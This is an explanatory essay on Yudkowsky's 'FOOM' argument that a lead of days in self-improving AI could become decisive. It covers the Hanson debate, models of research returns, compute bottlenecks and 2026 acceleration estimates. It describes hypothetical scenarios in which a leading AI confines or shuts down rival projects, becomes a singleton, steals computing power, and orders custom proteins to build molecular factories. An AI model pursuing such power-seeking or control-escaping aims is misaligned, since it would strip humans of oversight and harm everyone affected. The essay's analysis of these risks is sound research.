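# Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that a small lead in AI could become decisive through recursive self-improvement

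## What Yudkowsky claimed, and the debate in which he claimed it

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a writer and AI researcher who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). From 2008 to 2013 he argued that the first AI able to improve itself steadily could turn a lead of days into a gap that no rival could close. That AI could then stop or restrict every competitor, and what happened to everyone else would depend largely on its goals. His main opponent was Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who also expected machine intelligence to speed up economic growth enormously but thought that many projects would advance together.

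### Good's argument of 1965

The idea predates both men's work on it. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

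Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, started from this passage but relaxed two of its claims. He left the size of the explosion open, since it would depend on how much further improvement an AI gains by using its present ability to improve itself, which he called the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He also thought Good had greatly overestimated the ability an AI would need to start an explosion, because natural selection produced human beings without being able to write a computer science paper. His median guess was that an explosion would need much more than an improved optimizing compiler (a program that translates other programs and makes them run faster), but significantly less than an AI with John von Neumann's talent working faster, and on more lines of work at once, than any human designer. An AI in that range might be very good at computer science and still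 poor at other things, such as manipulating people.

### The exchange with Hanson

The debate began on the blog Overcoming Bias on 12 November 2008, when Hanson asked his readers to imagine UberTool, a company that makes tools that improve its own tools. It keeps the main improvements to itself and emerges only when its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered over the following weeks with posts on evolution, computing, nanotechnology and AI, and Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts.

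According to LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, he and Hanson debated the same themes in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Kaj Sotala drafted a summary of the dispute in 2012. Yudkowsky's technical report followed in April 2013. In *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released*, MIRI (2013) presented the 93-page report as the explanation of an open research problem. That description is fair, because much of the report is about how one might argue the question properly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collected the posts, a transcript of the live debate, Sotala's summary and the report.

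Hanson based his opposing view on how tools have improved so far, through thousands of small insights that accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky, who warned that he might be misrepresenting Hanson, took this to mean a large population of specialised AIs that trade knowledge and skills, so that the gains spread through the whole economy. Growth would compound as it does today, but with a much shorter doubling time of between a month and a year.

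### The terms

In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves AI systems, including itself, and the improved systems make the next round of improvements. Yudkowsky's example in 2008 was an AI asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI's own memory runs on the old algorithm, it can install the new one and work on its next problem with a better memory. Human inventors have never been able to improve their own brains in this way. Farming, writing and science changed what people knew and how many people there were, but the brain stayed much the same.

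In Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), recursive self-improvement means an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms. By 2013 he was also counting an AI that writes an entirely new AI, builds a better chip factory or earns money to rent more computers. Current usage is wider still. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes cases where humans still do almost all the work, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. So a company can have recursive self-improvement in this sense without anything like an intelligence explosion.

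Yudkowsky separated the two using a number from nuclear engineering. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces. The reaction sustains itself if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below. In AI, k is the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement produces. The first human-made reactor to sustain itself, in Chicago in December 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. The count rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the later decay of fission products. If k had been 1.0006 counting only the immediate ("prompt") neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

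The speed of improvement therefore depends on how long each cycle takes as well as on k. An AI that improves by rewriting its software, or by renting existing computers, can complete a cycle much faster than one that must wait for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky said explicitly that he was not arguing by analogy, and the reactor example is best read as a definition illustrated with numbers.

FOOM is Yudkowsky's word for a fast, steep rise in capability inside one AI system, and "hard takeoff" means the same thing. Much of his disagreement with Hanson is about whether the rise would happen inside one system, which leads to the distinction between local and global takeoff. In a local takeoff one project gets far ahead of all others, while in a global takeoff many projects advance together because they share and trade their improvements.

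Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with two cases in which gains build on earlier gains, but spread to those who are behind in only one. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because a country that is behind can easily import knowledge others have already produced. Chimpanzees never caught up with early humans in this way, because genetic improvements in the human line did not pass into the chimpanzee gene pool.

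The term "singleton" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and means a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. A superintelligent AI with nanotechnology that nobody else has would be a singleton, and so would a federal world government with its own military. In his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky called a technology "winner-take-all" if it tends to leave one local party with the *option* of becoming a singleton. This definition leaves open whether the party uses that option, and for what purpose.

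### The lead and the takeoff

Yudkowsky's time spans refer to two different things, which readers often confuse. One is the takeoff, the time an AI needs to go from roughly human ability (or less) to far beyond it. The other is the lead, the time between one project reaching a given capability and its nearest rival reaching it.

Yudkowsky's best-known statement on the takeoff is in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a December 2008 post in Hanson and Yudkowsky. He defines "fast" there as "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades", and says the result is an AI that can quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades. He was less specific in the 2013 report, writing that once an AI is on a sustained path of self-improvement, it might take "months or years, or days or seconds" to deserve the name "superintelligence". He had already declined to be more exact in *Hard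 Takeoff*, because recursion magnifies every small bump in the path, so that no mathematics could predict the course in numbers.

The earliest figures for the size of the lead come from *Total Nano Domination*, a post of 27 November 2008, and concern nanotechnology rather than self-improving AI. Yudkowsky first imagined a hundred groups racing to build self-replicating nanotechnology, with one of them a week ahead. He considered the idea that a week would be enough to take over the world, then withdrew it because the winner would still have to design weapons or some means of governing. Self-replication would also develop gradually, so the other groups would have partial versions by then.

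He next imagined a race to run emulated human brains on computers, in a world that already had advanced nanotechnology. The leader is one day ahead, and its emulated researchers run at ten thousand times human speed, so an hour of clock time gives them about a year of work, which they spend on making themselves faster. In a last variant, the lead is fifty minutes. Yudkowsky added that he did not really believe in this world, but was using it to illustrate that a race becomes more unstable, even between competitors who start level, as a project brings more of its supply chain and research in-house.

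Yudkowsky applies the claim to AI itself in section 3.9 of the 2013 report, where he sketches an "extremely local" takeoff. In this scenario, the leading AI's ability rises sharply towards the end, so a competitor that was "only seven days behind" now faces a large technological gap. The leading AI can then shut down, confine or restrict any rival it chooses, and the outcome is a singleton.

The leads in his worked examples range from fifty minutes to a week. Later writers consider leads of months. Ord, for instance, argues that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival "a few months behind", and so make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. That claim is weaker than Yudkowsky's and easier to defend, because a longer lead can matter even if AI capability rises less steeply.

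Suppose, for illustration, that two projects follow the same path, one seven days behind the other. The leader is about 1.3% ahead if capability doubles once a year, but ahead by a factor of 128 if it doubles every day. The leader's advantage depends on how much capability grows within those seven days, which the length of the whole takeoff may not show. A two-year takeoff could still make a week's lead decisive if most of the gain came in the final week. But the rival stays only seven days behind and will reach every level the leader reaches unless the leader prevents it, so steep growth alone gives a large but temporary advantage.

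Yudkowsky did not think that starting first guaranteed the lead. He allowed that a particular AI might need centuries to reach superintelligence, but replied that such an AI would be irrelevant because a later project on a faster path would overtake it.

### Three steps

The claim needs three things to be true, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the others.

1. **Growth is steep.** An AI makes large gains by doing better computer science than its inventors did, with computing power that it already has or can get quickly, and it can keep reinvesting those gains until it is far beyond human ability.
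2. **The gains stay with one project.** Rivals do not copy, buy or independently find the same improvements in time. In the extremely local sketch there are few leading projects, they keep most of their research secret, and their AIs differ so much in design that an improvement to one is of little use to another.
3. **Superior ability becomes control over rivals.** The AI turns thinking into power over the physical world. In Yudkowsky's standard illustration it works out how to predict the shapes of proteins (unsolved at the time), orders custom-made ones from commercial laboratories, and uses them to build molecular factories and then much faster computers.

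Yudkowsky did not regard these conditions as independent. He argued that large enough returns on reinvestment would produce a local FOOM whatever the other conditions were. His example, which he considered too extreme to be plausible, was a simple trick that gave its finder superintelligence and nanotechnology within five seconds. The runner-up would be very unlikely to find the same trick in those five seconds. The argument is sound for extreme cases, but it leaves open how steep growth has to be before secrecy and incompatible designs stop mattering, and most of the later dispute concerns less extreme growth.

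### How confident he was

In a November 2008 comment, Yudkowsky sorted technologies by their competitive landscape. In a smooth landscape, nobody wins everything, even if the competitors share nothing. In a somewhat steep one, one competitor will pull ahead through compound interest unless they share. In a landscape with upward cliffs, a single further discovery can give one competitor the option of taking over the world, even if all of them have shared their progress until then. He thought nanotechnology was probably somewhat steep, and he contended that AI naturally belonged in the category with cliffs.

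By 2013 Yudkowsky put his view more mildly, writing that his expectations "lean toward" the local scenario, mostly because he expected the returns on reinvestment to be large enough to outweigh his uncertainty about everything else. He gave less weight to the variety of AI designs, since he respected Hanson's argument that designs might converge. That argument, and the fact that open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing their algorithms, had moved him "significantly" towards thinking that the global scenario was "not completely unthinkable", though he attached no probability to any of this.

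He also asked readers not to label either scenario good or bad. An AI that gained great power would do good or harm according to its goals, and a global takeoff could leave humans behind just as thoroughly, because improvements that AIs trade with one another do not transfer to biological brains. Still, in 2008 he had called a future *without* a singleton the "obviously abhorrent" one, since its many armed parties would waste most of what they had on defence and on racing one another for resources. In 2013 he thought policy might affect which scenario occurred. If the two scenarios lay close together, a well-intentioned project with enough of a head start in money, computers and researchers might become a singleton even where a global takeoff was the default.

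## Whether AI research pays back enough to widen a lead

Yudkowsky's argument for steep growth starts from k, the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement produces. In his 2013 report, he described three cases as points along a spectrum.

If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". On many problems in computer science, each step in performance takes exponentially more computing power. If self-improvement were like this, an AI that spent work w on improving itself would gain only about log(w), and reinvesting that gain would add almost nothing. Engineers might still build a machine equal to John von Neumann, but a million copies would achieve only logarithmically more than one, and human experts would remain cheaper.

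If k is slightly above 1, the result is "combustion". The world economy is full of clever people who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades without collapsing or exploding. AI would do a slowly rising share of the world's thinking, and growth would speed up smoothly. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson.

An "explosion" needs k well above 1 and the short cycles that come from rewriting code or from renting (or stealing) time on existing computers. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would take fifty years to carry out the improvements it had planned. He thought 10,000 times as much computing power might make such an AI only ten times faster at improving itself. That would still cut the fifty years to five, and every later improvement would also run on the larger cluster.

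### The loop and the evidence for it

In a 2008 argument about reinvestment, Yudkowsky compared two investors. One holds a bond and spends the interest, so total earnings grow linearly, as y = mt, where t is time and m is the rate of return. The other uses each payment to buy more bonds, so dy/dt = my and the holding grows exponentially. He likened evolution and human science to the first investor, because natural selection stayed much the same while it improved brains, and brains stayed much the same while they improved technology. A self-improving AI would be like the second, because it would use each improvement to help make the next.

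Yudkowsky expected recursive self-improvement either to stall quickly or to accelerate rapidly. Smooth progress would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely. His slogan was that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is exponential with human researchers, so it would be odd if it stayed exponential once the improving computers did the research.

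Yudkowsky drew his evidence against stalling from human ancestry. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Brains grew about fivefold in five million years under roughly constant selection pressure, and ability seems to have risen at a steady or increasing rate. He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified", but it counts against the idea that self-improvement would fizzle because of logarithmic returns, at least up to human level.

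I doubt it can carry much more than that.

Evolution enlarged brains while it improved their design, so the evolutionary record cannot isolate the return on better software running on fixed hardware. Human designers might also use up the easy improvements much faster than evolution did. Yudkowsky answered that nobody had given a reason why the easy improvements should run out near human level rather than far above it.

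He also thought that adding more minds helps less than making minds larger or faster. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees cannot do what one human does. Similarly, a thousand scientists who exchange papers cannot match a single mind that has read all the papers and can connect their contents directly. He thought the design of minds mattered far more than their number, size or speed.

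The ranking matters now because AI companies can easily add minds by running more copies of a model. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues that extra agents mostly add speed. On harder problems, the gains from adding agents often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Naam is sceptical about the intelligence explosion, but he and Yudkowsky largely agree on this point.

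### What a seven-day lead is worth

Yudkowsky declined to model a takeoff numerically, so the following example is not his. In it, two projects improve according to dy/dt = my^p, where y is capability, m is a constant, and p measures how strongly current capability contributes to further improvement. The rival follows the same path as the leader, seven days behind.

| Exponent | Leader's capability divided by the rival's |
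|---|---|
| p = 1/2, starting from almost nothing | 1.16 on day 100; 1.01 on day 1,000 |
| p = 1 | Constant: 1.009 if capability doubles every 18 months, 2 if every week, 128 if every day |
| p = 2 | 1.23 with 30 days left before the leader's curve diverges, 8 with one day left, 169 with one hour left |

With p = 2, the equation gives infinite capability on a particular date, so in practice some physical limit takes over before then. At s days before that date, the ratio is (s + 7)/s.

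Under exponential growth, the absolute gap increases, but the leader stays ahead by the same factor. Two reactors with the same constant k, started a few minutes apart, would likewise keep the same ratio of neutrons while both ran. The relative lead grows only if p is above 1, which makes each doubling faster than the one before.

The reinvested bond, dy/dt = my, is the case p = 1, which is too weak for Yudkowsky's argument. His slogan about Moore's law implies faster growth. If technology already compounds while researchers' brains stay the same, researchers who improve in step with the technology would make it grow at a rate roughly proportional to y times y, or p = 2.

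The same equation casts doubt on the idea that a self-improvement loop must either stall or run away. If capability initially doubles every nine months, it goes to infinity in just over two years at p = 1.5, but in nearly eleven years at p = 1.1. At p = 0.9, growth slows only gradually. A fairly wide range of returns therefore allows years of progress at a pace humans can follow.

### Returns in current models

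Economists now ask this question about AI software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard model of innovation, dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β). L is research labour, and A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model to a given level. The exponent λ measures how much progress rises when more researchers work at once, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises.

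If AI does all the research, more efficient software lets the same computers supply more labour. L then grows in proportion to A, and dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). That exponent is the p of the seven-day example, and it is above 1 when r = λ/β exceeds 1. The ratio r is the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

The model exposes a weakness in the slogan about Moore's law. Cunningham and colleagues point out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing steadily. Chips improved exponentially while research effort was also increasing, so a fixed group of researchers would have made progress more and more slowly. Feeding the results back into research need not produce anything close to p = 2.

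The estimates for AI do not settle whether r is above or below 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded from data on how research effort has improved algorithms that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, even without more chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* agrees, but this adds little because both papers rely heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes the support for increasing returns as suggestive but highly uncertain, criticises both the data and the models, and calls for targeted experiments.

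Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop as it works now, while humans still do part of the research. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their calibration, progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs if one more point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate the current gain at about 9% per point, and they think it has been rising. A loop that is below the threshold today could still cross it once AI does the rest of the work, so the 9% estimate does not show that r is below 1.

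How much automation adds to research depends on which tasks it can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better software: it provides more AI labour from the same computers, and it shrinks the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The tasks in this model are complements, so plentiful labour on some cannot make up for scarce labour on others. Running more copies of an AI would then help much less than building AIs that can take over the remaining human tasks, which is close to how Yudkowsky ranks the two.

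### Computing power as a bottleneck

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and better software does not supply more of them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked how far labour can replace research computing, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a fixed stock of computers, and an explosion only requires r to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, the stock of computers limits research effort, however much labour is added. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find so quickly that human researchers alone could cause one, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

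In the intermediate case, σ = 1, how large r must be depends on labour's share of the research input. If labour and computing have equal shares, r must exceed 2.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's ratio of computing to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their baseline model gave σ = 2.58, which makes an explosion possible. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

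Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they set it at a third of training computing for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that the lower estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

Eth and Davidson found possible workarounds for the cost of experiments and the months it takes to train a new model. Smaller experiments could reduce the cost, but in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed saving doesn't change the condition for an intelligence explosion. To change it, AIs would have to keep getting better at using small experiments to predict the results of large ones.

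### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the feedback loop comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use.

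Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's overall judgement was that the rate of growth had doubled on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

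METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

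Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind these judgements because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Faster progress can also have other causes. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and warned that it might not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR also thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to faster progress in late 2025.

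A doubled pace implies a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers the increase from METR's result. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so software must have improved perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast; she uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experiments matter about equally, labour's contribution must have risen by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also become harder to find as research advances, which brings her rough estimate of the present speed-up to 10 times. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times.

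### Naam, Patel and what a doubled pace implies

Six weeks before METR published, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He refers to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their figures of 9% and 15% imply a shortfall of less than a factor of two, so the conclusion depends heavily on the inputs.

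Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration is out of date since METR's report, but his argument about diminishing returns still stands. He suggests that AI may have to keep improving just to maintain the current pace of progress. Cotra agrees, reasoning that the human workforce grows no faster than before, so the speed-up from AI must keep rising to hold progress at its new rate. Unlike Naam, she thinks it may well rise fast enough, and that the acceleration could compound.

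The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he argues that AI is already very good at well-defined mathematical problems, and that AI research consists largely of similar problems because companies care more about whether a method works than why. He cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

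One critic replied that most of the work is choosing measures an AI cannot game and building the data to train on them. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. In a study he had paid for, covering training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, but most of the gains in data came from filtering and synthetic text, which is ordinary machine-learning work. This is a good reply to the claim that AI cannot do the research, but it has less bearing on how quickly the returns diminish once AI does.

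METR's result does not settle that either, because a doubled pace is compatible with r well below 1. Suppose AI does the research, experiments are no constraint, and the number of computers running the AI grows at a steady rate g. Without feedback from better software, research effort would grow at g and software at rg. With feedback, effort also grows as the software improves, and software growth settles at rg/(1 − r), which is 1/(1 − r) times as fast. At r = 0.5, growth is twice as fast. An r of 0.60 to 0.67 would be enough to make software progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast, as in Cotra's reasoning. At any of these values of r, progress would slow down if the company stopped adding computers.

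A loop with r above 1 would also reach a doubled pace as it accelerated. To tell whether r is above 1, METR would need to see the pace keep rising while staff and computing stayed fixed, or to know how much research effort had produced the gain.

Even if algorithmic progress ran at twice its recent rate, a lead of days would bring only a small gain. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months. At that rate, a seven-day lead in software gives a 1.8% advantage in efficiency. At twice that rate, it gives 3.7%, and a six-month lead gives a factor of about 2.5. Software efficiency would have to double every week for a seven-day lead to give a factor of two, which is nearly twenty times as fast as the doubled rate.

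## Whether a lead stays with one project and becomes control

However fast AI improves, a project with a seven-day lead keeps it only if rivals fail to copy, buy or rediscover its discoveries in that time. In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky gave Hanson one reason to think they would fail. He argued that AI depends more on insight than nanotechnology does, so he expected wider gaps between AI projects.

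### Why Yudkowsky expected the gains to stay put

Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that hominids would not have pulled far ahead if their genes had spread to other primates, as knowledge spreads between countries, no matter how strongly each improvement to the brain favoured the next. So even very high returns produce a runaway leader only if something stops the gains from spreading.

Yudkowsky's main candidate for what might keep a lead with one project was the difficulty of translating between minds. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, a post of 3 December 2008, he pointed out that the author of a chess program could download a database of games, but not another program's understanding of them. He argued that even two AIs running identical code would form separate concepts of the first apple they saw, and would need a specially designed language to exchange thoughts about it. Translation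 would be far harder between AIs with different designs, and cheaper computing power would make it easier to skip translation and relearn everything from the raw data.

He thought the same barrier applied to improvements in code. An AI that could understand a rival's improvement and rebuild it for its own design could already do AI theory, and he expected the takeoff to have started by then, so trade between AIs would come too late to keep the competitors level. He made exceptions for AIs built to share with their own copies, and for superintelligences, which could probably overcome the problem.

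This argument about timing leaves out human researchers, who can read a rival's paper, hire its staff and rebuild its method by hand long before any AI can. Most AI techniques have spread this way.

Secrecy would block that channel, and Yudkowsky gave two motives for it. Hedge funds hide their methods to make money, and the physicist Leo Szilard did not immediately tell the world about nuclear chain reactions because he feared what others would do with them. But Stephen King earns more by selling a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers than by keeping it to himself, and an AI might likewise earn more from an invention by selling it to many other AIs.

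Yudkowsky answered that the incentive to sell a discovery disappears if its owner can exploit it fast enough. In his limiting case, superintelligence follows five seconds after the discovery. Even if a rival offered a billion dollars for the trick within the first second, the owner would do better to say nothing for the remaining four. The argument is convincing when the delay is that short. It is weaker if the discovery takes a year to exploit, because the money from selling it can buy a great many computers in the meantime, and rivals have a year to find it themselves.

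### Hanson's case for a shared takeoff

Hanson thought futurists habitually exaggerate how self-sufficient things will be. In *Dreams of Autarky*, a 1999 essay that he excerpted during the debate, he noted that people imagine independent colonies in space, although nobody bothers to build one in Antarctica or under the sea, where it would be easier. The idea of a local takeoff rests on two similar assumptions, that progress in AI depends only on advances one small group can keep producing at will, and that progress in AI alone is enough to take over everything else. Isolated groups do become more capable over time, he wrote, but so do connected ones, and the connected ones stay far ahead.

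Yudkowsky replied with an example from computing. Sending information costs almost nothing, yet the typical computer of 2008 did its own hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialised processors. He acknowledged that this proved nothing, and the example is less convincing today because most people who use AI send their questions to a distant data centre full of specialised chips.

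Hanson has since framed his case in terms of the size of innovations, which he calls lumps. He argues that most of the value comes from many small lumps, and that most of those come from practice, with abstract theory adding little. He accepts that a small, secretive team can sometimes make a large advance in a single product, such as a washing machine or a program that plays Go. But a nation that stopped sharing with other nations would only hurt itself, because its output depends on thousands of products. An AI that can do nearly all the mental work in an economy is closer in scope to a nation than to a washing machine, so Hanson expects many teams to build it together, with none of them far ahead.

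He also asks how one project could improve software faster than the rest of the world combined. Better software helps people write better software, but it helps those outside the project as well as those inside. He has never put the chance of a local takeoff at zero. To change his mind, he wants to see a dataset of software projects in which some class of AI work shows larger and more general advances than software usually does.

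Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* states the condition on which the two men disagree. Self-improvement can produce a single winner only if it is the *fastest* route to a better AI. If an AI could improve more quickly by trading with the rest of the economy, its progress would depend on everyone else's.

In Hoffman's model, an AI's intelligence increases with S^α H^β, where S is software, which the AI must write for itself, and H is hardware, which it must buy. The exponents measure how much each contributes. At every moment the AI divides its effort between improving its software and earning money for hardware. The best share for software is α/(α + β). If the two exponents are equal, the AI spends half its effort working for money, whatever hardware costs and however fast wages rise.

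Such an AI still depends on the outside economy for hardware, and a fall in chip prices would speed up its rivals too. But Hoffman assumes that nobody can buy the software, and so assumes the secrecy that Yudkowsky's argument depends on. The model also leaves out theft, and an AI that stole its computing power, as in one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, would not need to earn anything.

### How the barriers to sharing have held up

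Events have favoured Hanson on the diversity of designs. He predicted that AI, like other technologies, would start out in a confusing variety of forms and then settle on a few. Nearly all leading systems are now neural networks, and most use the same basic design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. An improvement to the transformer can help any company that learns of it with text, images and speech. The rest of AI has developed much like the open-source chess programs that had impressed Yudkowsky by 2013.

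Yudkowsky's prediction about learned content held up better, at least if taken literally. Engineers can combine two neural networks by averaging their internal numbers, but this generally works only if both were developed from the same partly trained model. Companies do not build a new flagship model by copying in parts of a rival's. They mostly train it again from data, as Yudkowsky said they would.

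Yudkowsky counted the need to relearn from data as one reason gains would stay local, but he did not foresee that the data could be another AI's answers. By 2023 hobbyists were improving small open models by training them on text generated by GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. This spread gains from one system to another without the need to translate anything between them. A leader can prevent this by keeping its best model for internal use, but then it gives up the revenue from selling access.

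Hanson's record on the importance of content is also mixed. He admired Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. They didn't, and Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc. Hanson also held the broader view that the knowledge in a system matters more than the cleverness of its design. That view looks much better now that language models are trained on a large share of everything people have written, most of which is open to every competitor.

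Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer might be enough to run a mind of roughly human ability, in which case a decisive discovery could come from almost anywhere. But training a leading model takes enormous clusters of chips that few organisations can pay for, so there are few leading projects, as his local scenario requires. Those few, however, are large companies that watch one another closely, and none can multiply its hardware in a week without others noticing.

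### A lead of months

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo took a position between Yudkowsky's and Hanson's, in which a lead of moderate length could be decisive. His *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) accepts for the sake of argument that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. His clearest example is warships, since one ship of a new type could sometimes defeat an entire fleet of the old. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a 30-year lead shrinks to between 3 years and 0.3 years, and technology companies sometimes have leads of that length. He put the chance that one project could take over, if it chose to, at 30% or more.

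Kokotajlo also answered Hanson's question about outrunning the rest of the world. If every project can use all published ideas plus its own secret ones, he argued, the project with the most secrets is ahead of each rival, even though the others together produce far more ideas. He did not expect leaks to become 10 to 100 times faster along with research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

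Daniel Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart get further apart in distance as they accelerate, but stay three seconds apart in time. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, as published research helps competing projects, the gap in seconds shrinks.

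A company might have secrets that would take its rivals three years to match at today's pace. If shared progress became ten times faster and the company's stock of secrets stayed the same, the rivals would catch up in less than four months. By Kokotajlo's scaling, the company would need a three-year lead.

The correction also applies to Yudkowsky's one-week lead. The lead stays at a week if the leader's own secret work drives the acceleration, but shrinks to about 17 hours if shared progress drives a tenfold speed-up. Very high returns on reinvestment therefore favour a single winner only when the returns come from private work, or when, as in the five-second case, the process is over before anyone can share progress.

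Kokotajlo still holds part of the position. He thinks that shorter leads become decisive as progress speeds up, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common. He also suggests that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive lead.

### How far apart the leaders are

In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture of computer science. This suggests that the leading companies are close together. The hypothesis held that no algorithm can solve a standard logic problem called 3-SAT in less than exponential time. By Anthropic's account, one of its internal Claude models found the core of a faster algorithm on 16 October, without human input. OpenAI released its own refutation on 26 October. The ten-day gap does not measure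 the distance between the companies, because it runs from Anthropic's discovery to OpenAI's publication.

Near-ties like these support Hanson's view on the size of leads. They also show that a project may gain little by keeping a result secret if a rival with similar models is about to find it anyway. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind, but the best of them trail the best closed models by only some months.

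None of this refutes Yudkowsky's argument, in which a lead of only seven days could be enough. Two companies that look level on every test could easily be a week apart. His local scenario begins with a near-tie, and the gap opens only when the leader's ability shoots up. The near-ties would count against him only if they continued while one company's AI was improving itself very steeply, and nobody has yet observed that.

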